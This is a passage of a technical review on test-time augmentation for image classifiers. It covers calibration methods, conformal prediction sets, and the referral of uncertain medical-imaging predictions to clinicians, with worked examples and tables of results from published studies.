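|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 or 0.20 (calibrated) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 or 0.35 (underconfident) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Averaging predictions over the augmented copies almost perfectly corrects the overconfident network but worsens the calibration of the other two. The calibrated network becomes underconfident because agreement between copies is further evidence for the answer, and averaging doesn't account for it. For example, if two copies with independent errors both give an answer a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the answer is right 94% of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because real copies share most of their mistakes.

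Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern in ensembles on CIFAR-100. Averaging overconfident networks cut the ECE from 0.098 to 0.059. When they first calibrated each network with its own temperature, averaging raised the ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. The averaged prediction was also more accurate (78.4% against 70.8%), which widened the gap between its accuracy and its confidence. Test-time augmentation had the same mixed effect on the small medical images in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*.

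The remedy is to average the predictions first and then fit the temperature, which brought the ECE of Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble down to 0.034. In all their experiments the best temperature was below 1, so it sharpened the probabilities. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 turns the calibrated network's average of 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which restores perfect calibration. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling the separate predictions before averaging can change the predicted class, while scaling the average can't. Ashukha and colleagues' calibrated log-likelihood also applies the temperature after averaging.

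### Few labels and shifted data

Fitting a temperature takes labelled data, which hospitals often lack, and the fit may not hold at another hospital. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), an earlier paper than *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether altered copies help in these conditions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a standard calibration method, such as temperature scaling, on unaltered validation images.
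2. For each new image, average the logits of the original and four altered copies.
3. Apply the calibration method to the averaged logits.

The copies combined a random mirror flip, a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a zoom of up to 10%, a small change in brightness and a slight warp. Hekler and colleagues didn't tune these settings to any dataset.

Averaging logits generally lowers confidence less than averaging probabilities. If a network gives a disease a probability of 0.99 on one augmented copy and 0.55 on another, averaging the probabilities gives 0.77, but averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.92.

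Hekler and colleagues tested nine networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of melanomas and nevi. The table gives the average results with temperature scaling, first without augmented copies and then with them. The Brier scores are sums of the squared errors over the classes.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% → 97.1% | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.047 → 0.043 |
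| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% → 85.2% | 0.026 → 0.023 | 0.226 → 0.215 |
| Skin lesions | 85.1% → 86.9% | 0.027 → 0.033 | 0.212 → 0.193 |

On the skin photographs, the ECE rose slightly with all four calibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried, while accuracy, the Brier score and the log-likelihood improved. The rises were smaller than the variation between the nine networks, so they may be noise. But some underconfidence would not be surprising, because the team fitted the calibration to single runs and then applied it to averages.

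The benefit was clearer on shifted data, where networks are usually overconfident and lower confidence helps. On CIFAR images with 19 kinds of corruption, test-time augmentation lowered the average ECE of each calibration method at every severity, and on CIFAR-100 it did so for every kind of corruption. For skin networks trained on photographs from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, it lowered both the Brier score and the log-loss on photographs from New York and Sydney.

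The New York results also show what a doctor would gain by discarding predictions below a confidence threshold. The set has 830 photographs, and the table gives the results for a ResNet-34.

| Threshold | Uncalibrated: kept | Uncalibrated: correct | Temperature scaling: kept | Temperature scaling: correct | Scaling and copies: kept | Scaling and copies: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 816 | 71.2% | 794 | 71.5% | 787 | 73.7% |
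| 0.80 | 760 | 72.6% | 540 | 75.2% | 540 | 78.7% |
| 0.95 | 666 | 74.3% | 130 | 83.8% | 119 | 85.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, temperature scaling keeps 540 photographs with or without the copies, and the copies raise the share of correct predictions by 3.5 points. However, the network was still overconfident, since only 85.7% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.95 were correct, when at least 95% should have been. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look because 614 of the 830 photographs show nevi, so always answering "nevus" would be right 74% of the time.

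To test the effect of having few labels, Hekler and colleagues refitted the calibration methods with as few as 100 of the 1,000 skin images set aside for calibration. Temperature scaling performed almost as well with fewer images, with or without augmented copies. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy, got much worse with few images. The copies improved it at every calibration set size, but it still needed more data than temperature scaling.

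### Blending without changing the predicted class

A developer may want better probabilities without any risk that averaging spoils a correct diagnosis. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed two methods that guarantee this, V-ATTA and M-ATTA. Both blend the prediction on the original picture, $p^0$, with a combined prediction from the copies, $q$:

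$$p = (1-\omega)\,p^0 + \omega\, q$$

To compute $q$, V-ATTA learns one weight for each kind of alteration, and M-ATTA learns one for each pair of alteration and class. With four kinds of alteration and 100 classes, V-ATTA has 4 weights and M-ATTA has 400. Each method also learns an upper limit $\omega^*$ for the blending weight $\omega$, and fits all these parameters by minimising the log-loss on labelled validation images.

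For each picture, $\omega$ is then the largest value up to $\omega^*$ at which $p$ has the same top class as $p^0$. The software starts at $\omega^*$ and goes down in steps of 0.01 until the original class is on top. This search always succeeds because at $\omega = 0$ the blend is the original prediction. Since no predicted class changes, the accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a network gives a mole a 0.6 probability of melanoma, and the learned limit on the weight of the copies is 0.8. If the copies give 0.7, both predict melanoma, so the full weight applies and the final probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68. If the copies give 0.2, the full weight would lower the probability to 0.28 and change the diagnosis to nevus. With weight $\omega$, the probability is $0.6 - 0.4\omega$, which stays above 0.5 only while $\omega$ is below 0.25. The software therefore stops at 0.24, which gives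 0.504. The prediction is still melanoma, but the disagreement has lowered its confidence almost to 0.5, the minimum with two classes.

Conde and colleagues tested the methods with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AID, a set of aerial photographs, and fitted the weights on 1,000 validation images for each dataset. Their Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. None of the methods in the table changes the accuracy.

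| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, AID | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, CIFAR-100 | Brier, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.136 | 0.049 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| V-ATTA | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.127 | 0.028 |
| M-ATTA | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.026 |

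The augmented copies add little when judged by ECE alone, and isotonic regression does as well or better on all three datasets. The copies do better on Brier score, especially on the aerial photographs (AID), where V-ATTA scores 0.028 against 0.048 for isotonic regression. With accuracy fixed, a lower Brier score can come from better calibration or from clearer separation between right and wrong predictions. V-ATTA's ECE on AID was slightly higher than isotonic regression's, so its advantage there must come mostly from separation. This makes sense because isotonic regression only adjusts the confidence from a single run, while the copies provide new evidence about the picture.

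M-ATTA overfitted the validation images. Its Brier score on them was better than V-ATTA's for every dataset, but it was worse on the CIFAR test images. On CIFAR-10, M-ATTA overtook V-ATTA with between 2,500 and 4,000 validation images. On CIFAR-100, where it has ten times as many weights, it was still worse with 5,000.

On shifted data, every calibration method lowered the ECE, but it stayed high. With noise and blur added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the ECE was 0.313 for the plain network, 0.224 with temperature scaling and 0.205 with V-ATTA. On aerial photographs from a different collection, the three values were 0.306, 0.200 and 0.190.

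### DualTTA: letting some predictions change

V-ATTA can lower the network's confidence in a wrong diagnosis but never correct it. DualTTA, which Le and colleagues introduced in 2026 for commercial radiology software, relaxes that restriction. It makes 18 altered copies of each CT scan by applying scaling, rotation, shearing, motion blur, noise and undersampling at three strengths each. Like AugTTA, it learns a separate weight for each copy, and like V-ATTA, it blends the weighted predictions with the prediction on the original scan.

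DualTTA follows V-ATTA's rule strictly while learning the weights. After training, it makes an exception if the copies' combined prediction is more confident than the original by over 0.10, and applies the full blending weight even if the diagnosis changes. For the mole above, the original prediction is 0.6 for melanoma and the copies' prediction is 0.8 for nevus. The difference of 0.2 exceeds 0.10, so the probability of melanoma falls to 0.28 and the diagnosis becomes nevus. If the copies' prediction were only 0.65 for nevus, the difference would be 0.05 and the diagnosis would remain melanoma.

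Le and colleagues describe this exception as a way to correct overconfident errors, but it can't correct the most confident ones. A probability can't exceed 1, so when the original prediction has a confidence of 0.90 or higher, the copies' confidence can't exceed it by more than 0.10. DualTTA can lower the confidence of such a prediction but can't overturn it.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three networks, trained from different random seeds, for lung clots and brain bleeds.

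| Method | ECE, lung clots | Brier, lung clots | ECE, brain bleeds | Brier, brain bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 ± 0.017 | 0.231 | 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 ± 0.014 | 0.231 | 0.032 ± 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Equal average | 0.161 ± 0.043 | 0.198 | 0.058 ± 0.022 | 0.079 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 ± 0.030 | 0.193 | 0.030 ± 0.013 | 0.075 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 ± 0.041 | 0.185 | 0.029 ± 0.011 | 0.074 |

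On lung clots, DualTTA cut the ECE by more than half, while temperature scaling didn't reduce it. The evidence that DualTTA is better than V-ATTA is weak, because the difference of 0.020 is smaller than the variation between seeds. On brain bleeds, DualTTA, V-ATTA and temperature scaling perform about equally well, but temperature scaling needs one run of the network instead of 19. Plain averaging didn't help there, as one would expect for a network that was already fairly well calibrated.

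Temperature scaling may have failed on lung clots because, with two classes, it can only move probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, so it can't correct a network that overestimates every patient's risk. Platt scaling can, because it fits an offset as well as a scale, but Le and colleagues didn't test it. Temperature scaling needs only the model's output probabilities, although Le and colleagues list it among the methods that need access to the inside of the model. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which the softmax cancels, and Rahaman and Thiery's formula for temperature scaling starts from the probabilities. A hospital with labelled scans could therefore try both kinds of scaling on a closed product before adding extra runs.

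About 24% of the scans in the lung-clot dataset show a clot. If the test scans have the same share, giving every patient a probability of 0.24 would get a Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, slightly better than DualTTA's 0.185, and an ECE close to zero. The augmented copies improved the network's calibration, but it could still barely tell patients with clots from those without. On brain bleeds, the AUROC was already about 0.94 to 0.96, and the copies didn't systematically improve it either.

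It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to a real hospital. The weights came from 1,838 labelled validation scans for lung clots and 2,174 for brain bleeds, drawn from the same collections as the test scans. The "black boxes" were the team's own networks, built from a public CT model and then frozen, so nobody has yet tried DualTTA on a commercial product or on scans from a new scanner. Using only one kind of alteration, or only one strength, improved results on lung clots less than using all 18 copies, but made little difference on brain bleeds.

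### Prediction sets with a guarantee

All these methods aim for calibrated probabilities but can't guarantee them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, instead produces a prediction set, a list of candidate answers guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated.

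The common version is split conformal prediction, in which $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the network did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat q$.
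4. For a new input, compute the score that each possible label would get if it were the true one, and put every label with a score of at most $\hat q$ in the set.

Suppose a clinic has nine labelled photographs and accepts an error rate of 20%. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.75, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. For a new photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for nevus and 0.15 for keratosis, the set contains melanoma and nevus. For a clearer photograph with a probability of 0.96 for melanoma, the set contains only melanoma.

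The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under this assumption, the score of the new photograph's true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the ten scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the set contains the true label with a probability of 8/10. In general, this probability, called the coverage, is at least $1-\alpha$. With nine photographs and an error rate of 5%, the threshold's position would be 10, beyond the end of the list, and the set would have to include every label to keep the guarantee. Avoiding this at the same error rate takes at least 19 examples.

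The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. Coverage of 95% could mean 97% for nine in ten patients and 77% for the rest, who might have a rare skin type. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

The guarantee also fails if the data drift after calibration. On a real dataset in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long time.

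### Smaller sets from altered copies

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, but a set of 40 candidate labels is of little help, so researchers try to make sets smaller at the same coverage. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing the probabilities from a single run with a weighted combination over altered copies of the input. The weights are learned much as in AugTTA, and the conformal procedure then runs as usual.

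Their scores, APS and RAPS, are more elaborate than 1 minus a probability. APS ranks the classes from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the label in question, counting only a random fraction of that label's own probability. RAPS adds a penalty for large sets. Both scores depend on how many wrong classes rank above the true one.

The team used three datasets: ImageNet, iNaturalist (10,000 species) and CUB-Birds (200 kinds of birds). They made the copies with 12 alterations, including sharpness and contrast changes, small shifts and rotations, a crop and a mirror flip. The table gives the average number of labels per prediction set for a ResNet-50 with RAPS, first with a single run and then with the weighted copies.

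| Dataset | 99% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37.8 → 31.2 | 5.6 → 4.9 | 2.5 → 2.3 |
| iNaturalist | 61.4 → 53.2 | 8.0 → 6.7 | 2.9 → 2.6 |
| CUB-Birds | 15.3 → 14.0 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 2.0 → 1.9 |

Test-time augmentation made the sets about 10% smaller on average while coverage stayed on target. On ImageNet with a 95% target, coverage was 95.1% without augmentation and 95.2% with it. The gains were least reliable on the bird dataset, possibly because it had fewer than 3,000 labelled validation images to split between learning the weights and setting the threshold. Larger networks also benefited on ImageNet. At 99% coverage, a ResNet-101 with augmented copies produced sets averaging 25.7 labels, compared with 29.6 for the more accurate ResNet-152 without them.

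Much of the gain on ImageNet did not depend on learned weights. An equal average using only a slight random crop and a mirror flip gave sets of 31.7, 4.9 and 2.3 labels, almost the same as the learned combination of 12 alterations. Learning mattered more when the list contained harmful alterations. An equal average over all 12 gave 35.6 labels at 99% coverage, and the learned weights improved on this partly by giving blur, shear and reduced sharpness zero weight.

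The augmented copies shrank the sets mostly by raising the rank of true classes that the network had ranked low, for instance from 200th place to 100th. This does not change accuracy, but a set that covers the true class must also include the labels ranked above it, so a higher rank means fewer wrong labels in the set. Corrected best guesses accounted for only 3% of the sets that became smaller. Classes that initially had the largest sets benefited the most.

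The copies made a bigger difference with APS, cutting the ImageNet sets from 98.5 labels to 69.0 at a 99% coverage target. But these sets missed the target even on ordinary test images, with coverage of 98.0% for single runs and 98.5% with copies. At a 95% target, coverage was 93.1% and 94.3%. The copies can't be the cause, since coverage also fell short without them. The shortfall suggests that the software departed in some detail from the procedure that the theorem covers, so users should check coverage on labelled data instead of assuming it.

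Shanmugam and colleagues also tested their method on four kinds of image corruption from a standard benchmark, with weights and thresholds learned on clean images. Augmented copies made the prediction sets 14% smaller on average without lowering coverage. But coverage under corruption fell short of the target with or without the copies, as the theory would predict when data are no longer exchangeable. A small set for a corrupted image is therefore not a reason to trust the prediction.

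### Which data may be used to learn the weights

The weights and the threshold must be set using separate examples. Shanmugam and colleagues used 20% of their labelled validation images to learn the weights and the other 80% to find the threshold. Once the weights are fixed, the software processes calibration and new images the same way, so they remain exchangeable.

If the same images did both jobs, the weights would suit those images particularly well. Their scores would be too low compared with those of new images, and so would the threshold, and the sets would be too small to reach the promised coverage. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) gives a worst case for scores that developers have fitted to some of the calibration examples. If $u$ examples helped to fit the score, $f$ are fresh, and the threshold is the $r$-th smallest score, the coverage can be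 as low as

$$\frac{\max(r-u,\,0)}{f+1}$$

The reason is that the $u$ reused examples may have the lowest scores, in which case the threshold is only the $(r-u)$-th smallest fresh score. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 95%, $r$ is 95. If 20 of the examples were also used to fit the score, the worst-case coverage is 75/80, or 93.75%. If all 99 were, the formula gives zero, so there is no guarantee.

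The actual loss of coverage is probably much smaller when thousands of images determine a dozen weights. *SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) takes this approach with a related method and bounds the loss by the complexity of the family of scores available to the fitting. The bound shrinks as the data grow, but a separate calibration set gives the ordinary guarantee at any sample size.

The same rule applies to every choice that depends on labels, including which alterations to use, how strong to make them and what temperature to apply. A developer can make these choices with any data not used for calibration. The network's own training images are allowed, but they are a poor guide because the network has already learned their labels. An equal average over flips and crops chosen in advance needs no labelled images, so the whole validation set can be used to set the threshold.

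The calibration images must also go through the same alterations and averaging as the new ones. Hekler and colleagues' shortcut of calibrating on single runs and averaging at test time would void the conformal guarantee, because averaged scores have a different distribution from single-run scores.

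## Finding wrong predictions and referring uncertain cases to people

A clinic often needs to decide only whether to use the network's answer or send the patient to a doctor, which is simpler than listing the possible diagnoses in a prediction set. It can run the network on each patient's altered copies and rank the patients by the spread of the predictions. It then uses the network's answers for patients whose spread is at or below some threshold and refers the rest.

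### Risk, coverage and the threshold

Coverage is the share of cases in which the user accepts the network's answer. Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In a hypothetical example with ten patients ordered by increasing spread, the network is wrong about the third, eighth and tenth.

| Patients referred | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
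| 0 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 7 | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 100% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every possible coverage. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of referred cases. In this example, referring three patients halves the risk, but referring a few more raises it again. The network gives nearly the same wrong answer on every copy of the third patient's image, so that patient stays in the accepted group, and the mistake makes up a larger share of the group as it shrinks.

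If doctors have time to review a tenth of the patients, the threshold is the spread that a tenth of past patients exceeded, and finding it requires no labels. Setting a threshold to limit risk does require labelled cases, and the risk estimate is rough when errors are few. If 3 of 300 accepted cases have wrong answers, the observed risk is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Choosing the best of many thresholds on the same cases also makes the estimate too optimistic.

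### Why a better detector can belong to a worse model

Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing error-detection AUROCs between models, which can be badly misleading. Suppose model A is wrong about 20 of 100 patients. Sixteen of these errors have a larger spread than every correct answer, and the spreads of the other four are distributed evenly among those of the correct answers. The AUROC is (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.90.

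Model B is model A after better training has fixed the sixteen obvious errors. Only the four hidden errors remain, so B's AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. Yet B has a risk of 4% when it answers for all 100 patients, while A has a risk of 4.8% even after referring sixteen of them. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the risk over all coverages, correctly ranks B as better, at about 0.04 compared with 0.06 for A (lower is better).

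*Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020) rescales this area so that the worst possible ranking of a network's errors gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The rescaled area works well for comparing two scores for the same network, but not for comparing different networks, because model A would still get a better value than model B.

### Referring eye photographs

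Ayhan and Berens tested referral on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017) had already argued that an automated system should report its uncertainty with every decision, because the line between healthy and diseased is not always clear and some photographs are hard for doctors to judge too.

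Ayhan and Berens made copies of each photograph by cropping, resizing and changing colours, then ranked the photographs by the spread of the outputs for their copies. According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, the AUROC for the remaining patients rose as they referred the uncertain ones to people.

A rising curve shows that the network does worse on patients with a large spread. But almost any score that picks out patients near the cut-off gives a rising curve, including the probability from a single run, where a value near 0.5 marks a doubtful case. Running the network on augmented copies is worth the extra computation only if it gives a better curve than the single-run probability does.

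### Does it beat the plain top probability?

Bahat and Shakhnarovich made this comparison directly, using trained image classifiers without changing them. They kept each network's prediction on the original picture and scored it in two ways. The baseline was the top probability from that one run. Their own score was the average probability of the same class over the original and its altered copies. They chose the alterations using a labelled 2% to 10% of each dataset and tested on the remaining pictures. The chosen sets had 13 to 40 versions of each picture, mostly small shifts and mirror images. The table gives their rescaled area, multiplied by 100.

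| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Top probability, one run | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 93.8% | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 74.4% | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 79.3% | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG-8 | 89.6% | 69.0 | 83.9 |

The average over copies did best every time, but by little more than a point except on the house numbers. With the ResNeXt, a user who tolerates a 1% risk could accept predictions for 818 more of the 49,000 ImageNet pictures. This raises coverage by 1.7 points but takes about two dozen runs per picture.

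On the house numbers, coverage at a 1% risk rose from 17% to 56%. With coverage held at 56%, the risk fell by 2.49 percentage points. Bahat and Shakhnarovich convert this to 567 more correct pictures by taking 2.49% of all 22,778 pictures, but risk is measured only on the accepted ones, so the gain is about 320. The single-run probability was an unusually poor guide to errors on this dataset, which left a lot of room for improvement.

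Some of the chosen alterations were large, such as shifts of up to 14 pixels in the house-number pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The best alterations for finding errors may therefore differ from those that imitate a slightly different photograph. Mirroring the house numbers did not help, as one would expect for digits. Confidence from the mirrored picture alone scored 38.6, compared with 68.1 for the original.

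They also trained two versions of a classifier on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, one with mirrored training pictures and one without. Adding the mirror image to the score gained 1.39 points for the network trained without mirrored pictures and only 0.25 for the other. Training on an alteration teaches a network to give the same answer under it, so agreement under that alteration is weaker evidence that the answer is right. With the full set of alterations, the gains were closer, at 1.84 and 1.28 points.

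They refined this further by drawing random samples from the copies, with repeats allowed, and ranking the pictures by how often their resampled scores came near the top. This raised the CIFAR-100 score from 88.1 to 88.9 but lowered the house-number score from 83.9 to 81.2. The method also ranks all the pictures together, which is awkward for a clinic that sees one patient at a time.

All of this evidence concerns the average, not the spread. Bahat and Shakhnarovich give two images with the same average the same score, even if the copies of one agree and the copies of the other conflict. Their results are good evidence that averaged confidence ranks errors a little better than single-run confidence, but they don't show whether disagreement adds anything. On clean images, the top probability beat Kalita and Singh's disagreement score, which is a reason to doubt that disagreement helps.

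### Augmented copies and dropout on the same scans

Wang and colleagues, whose derivation treated the spread as image uncertainty, also ran the best-known comparison of test-time augmentation with Monte Carlo dropout. The first task used MRI scans of 60 fetuses in the second trimester, with 40 fetuses for training, 4 for validation and 16 (1,180 slices) for testing. One radiologist outlined each brain, and a more senior one corrected the outline where they disagreed. The second task used 285 brain-tumour studies from a public competition, each with four kinds of MRI scan. They used 50 of these studies for testing.

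For each task they trained three network designs, with and without augmented training images, and tested every trained network in four ways: a single plain run, repeated runs with dropout, repeated runs on altered copies of the image, and repeated runs with both. The repeated methods used 20 runs for each fetal slice and 40 for each tumour scan, by which point accuracy had levelled off. The table gives the average Dice score, multiplied by 100, for the networks trained with augmentation.

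| Task and network | One run | Dropout | Altered copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, FCN | 92.03 | 92.08 | 92.79 | 92.85 |
| Fetal brain, U-Net | 91.93 | 92.00 | 92.88 | 92.90 |
| Fetal brain, P-Net | 91.98 | 92.01 | 93.05 | 93.14 |
| Tumour, W-Net | 88.76 | 88.92 | 90.07 | 90.35 |
| Tumour, 3D U-Net | 88.43 | 88.52 | 89.41 | 89.60 |
| Tumour, V-Net | 87.44 | 87.56 | 88.38 | 88.57 |

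Altered copies improved every network by 0.8 to 1.3 points, while dropout never improved one by more than 0.2. Adding dropout to the copies made no significant difference. For the fetal U-Net, the copies reduced the average distance between the predicted and true outlines from 2.12 mm to 1.70 mm.

Augmented copies at test time did not fully make up for training without augmentation. A fetal U-Net trained that way scored 90.26 in a single run and 91.64 with the copies, slightly below the 91.93 that the same design reached in a single run after augmented training.

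Wang and colleagues then grouped pixels by uncertainty and measured the error rate in each group. With dropout, the error rate climbed steeply while the uncertainty was still low, so many wrong pixels looked nearly certain. With altered copies it climbed more slowly, which means fewer confident errors. Their example images show why. Dropout uncertainty was high mostly along the border of the brain or tumour, and low in some larger regions that the network had wrongly included or missed. Predictions for the altered copies differed in those regions.

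They also plotted the volume variation coefficient of whole structures against the segmentation error. Both methods gave larger coefficients for worse segmentations, and the slope was steeper for altered copies. They took the steeper slope as a sign of a better indicator, but doubling every coefficient would double the slope without changing the ranking of patients, and only the ranking matters for referral. The altered copies produced larger coefficients overall, so scale may explain part of the difference in slope.

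The evidence on errors consists of plots, with no AUROC or risk-coverage curve to quantify the difference between the methods. The researchers also seem to have compared each method's uncertainty with the errors in its own segmentations, so the detection problems differed slightly between the two methods. They did not test deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty, although they mention that fusing three W-Nets, one per viewing direction, might serve as one. They also did not set an uncertainty threshold and refer cases to people. Their experiments show that uncertainty from altered copies rises with error and beats dropout at a single dropout rate of 0.5, but they do not show that it would help a radiologist.

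### Deciding which pixels to refer

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tackled that missing step in 2026. It judged uncertainty maps by the errors left after a reviewer takes over the doubtful pixels. The uncertainty in its tracings of retinal vessels came either from the variance across the six copies or from the mutual information across the 30 dropout runs. The study compared three rules for choosing pixels:

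- A global threshold refers every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds one fixed value.
- An adaptive threshold refers a fixed share of the pixels in each photograph, starting with the most uncertain.
- A confidence-weighted rule uses the score $s = u(1-c)$, where $u$ is the uncertainty and $c = 2|p - 0.5|$ measures how far the predicted probability $p$ lies from 0.5.

Under the last rule, two pixels with the same uncertainty of 0.05 can get different scores. A pixel with a probability of 0.52 scores 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048, while one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, so the reviewer sees the first pixel sooner.

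| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels referred | Error rate, all pixels | Error rate, accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 6.58% | 4.84% |
| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 6.58% | 3.79% |
| Dropout | Confidence-weighted | 10.9% | 6.58% | 3.37% |
| Altered copies | Global | 13.2% | 6.40% | 2.87% |
| Altered copies | Adaptive | 25.0% | 6.40% | 1.31% |
| Altered copies | Confidence-weighted | 12.1% | 6.40% | 2.88% |

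With altered copies, the adaptive rule cut the error rate by 80%. The choice of rule mattered a great deal for dropout, where the global threshold referred a third of all pixels and achieved the least, possibly because the study set its thresholds on only four photographs. Confidence weighting greatly improved the dropout results but had almost no effect on those for the copies. This suggests that the plain probability contained information about errors that the dropout score lacked but the variance across copies already mostly reflected.

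The size of the advantage over dropout differs between the study's tables. In the main results, altered copies reach an AUROC of 0.881 for finding wrong pixels, and 30 dropout runs reach 0.722. A later table gives 0.838 for 30 dropout runs, which would shrink the gap from 0.16 to 0.04. In five-fold cross-validation on the 20 training photographs, the error-detection AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Because the study used 20 test photographs from one dataset and one network design, the ordering of the methods is more believable than the size of the gap.

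The results list the single run with an AUROC of 0.5 because one run has no spread. But a single run still gives every pixel a probability, and the distance of that probability from 0.5 could have served as a comparison score with no extra runs. Without that comparison, the study shows that altered copies beat dropout for referral, but not that they are necessary.

The study also found that temperature scaling left the ranking of pixels unchanged, which it explained by the fact that scaling preserves the order of probabilities. That holds when the user scales only the averaged probability, but scaling each copy's output before averaging can change the ranking. Suppose one pixel gets 0.45 and 0.55 on two copies and another gets 0.90 and 0.98. Their standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.04, so the first looks more uncertain. A temperature of 2 changes the pairs to about 0.475 and 0.525, and 0.75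 and 0.875. The standard deviations become 0.025 and 0.0625, so the second pixel now goes to the reviewer first.

Even with the best rule, referring a quarter of the pixels in a 512 × 512 photograph means that people must check 65,536 pixels, many of them scattered along vessel edges. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* acknowledges that such fragmented maps may be impractical for people to check. Referring whole photographs would be easier but would also include the parts that the network got right.

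### Errors that the copies share

The most dangerous errors in retinal screening are thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background, because no uncertainty threshold will get them referred to a person. Bisbal and colleagues had the same problem when labelling brain arteries. They trained three networks to label nine major arteries, using scans of 25 patients with narrowed arteries and 10 healthy volunteers. Their uncertainty maps showed the standard deviation across the seven copies at each voxel.

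In the patient with the best results, the few errors were mostly where vessels branch, and the maps showed high uncertainty there. The patient with the worst results had an unusual extra vessel close to an artery at the back of the brain. Two of the networks, a standard UNet and an attention-based design called CS-Net, labelled it as that artery with little uncertainty, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to people would have missed both errors. The third, nnU-Net, which adapts its settings to the dataset, correctly left the vessel unlabelled but showed fairly high uncertainty, so the same rule would have flagged its correct prediction.

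All three networks made errors on the same patient's severely narrowed artery. Uncertainty was high throughout that artery for nnU-Net, but in only part of it for the other two. Bisbal and colleagues connect this to calibration, since an overconfident network gives nearly the same output on every augmented copy even where it is wrong. The ECE was 0.012 for the UNet, 0.008 for CS-Net and 0.006 for nnU-Net. That order fits their explanation, but there were only three networks and the differences were small. They also compared the uncertainty maps only by eye and did not calculate how well uncertainty ranked errors across all 35 scans.

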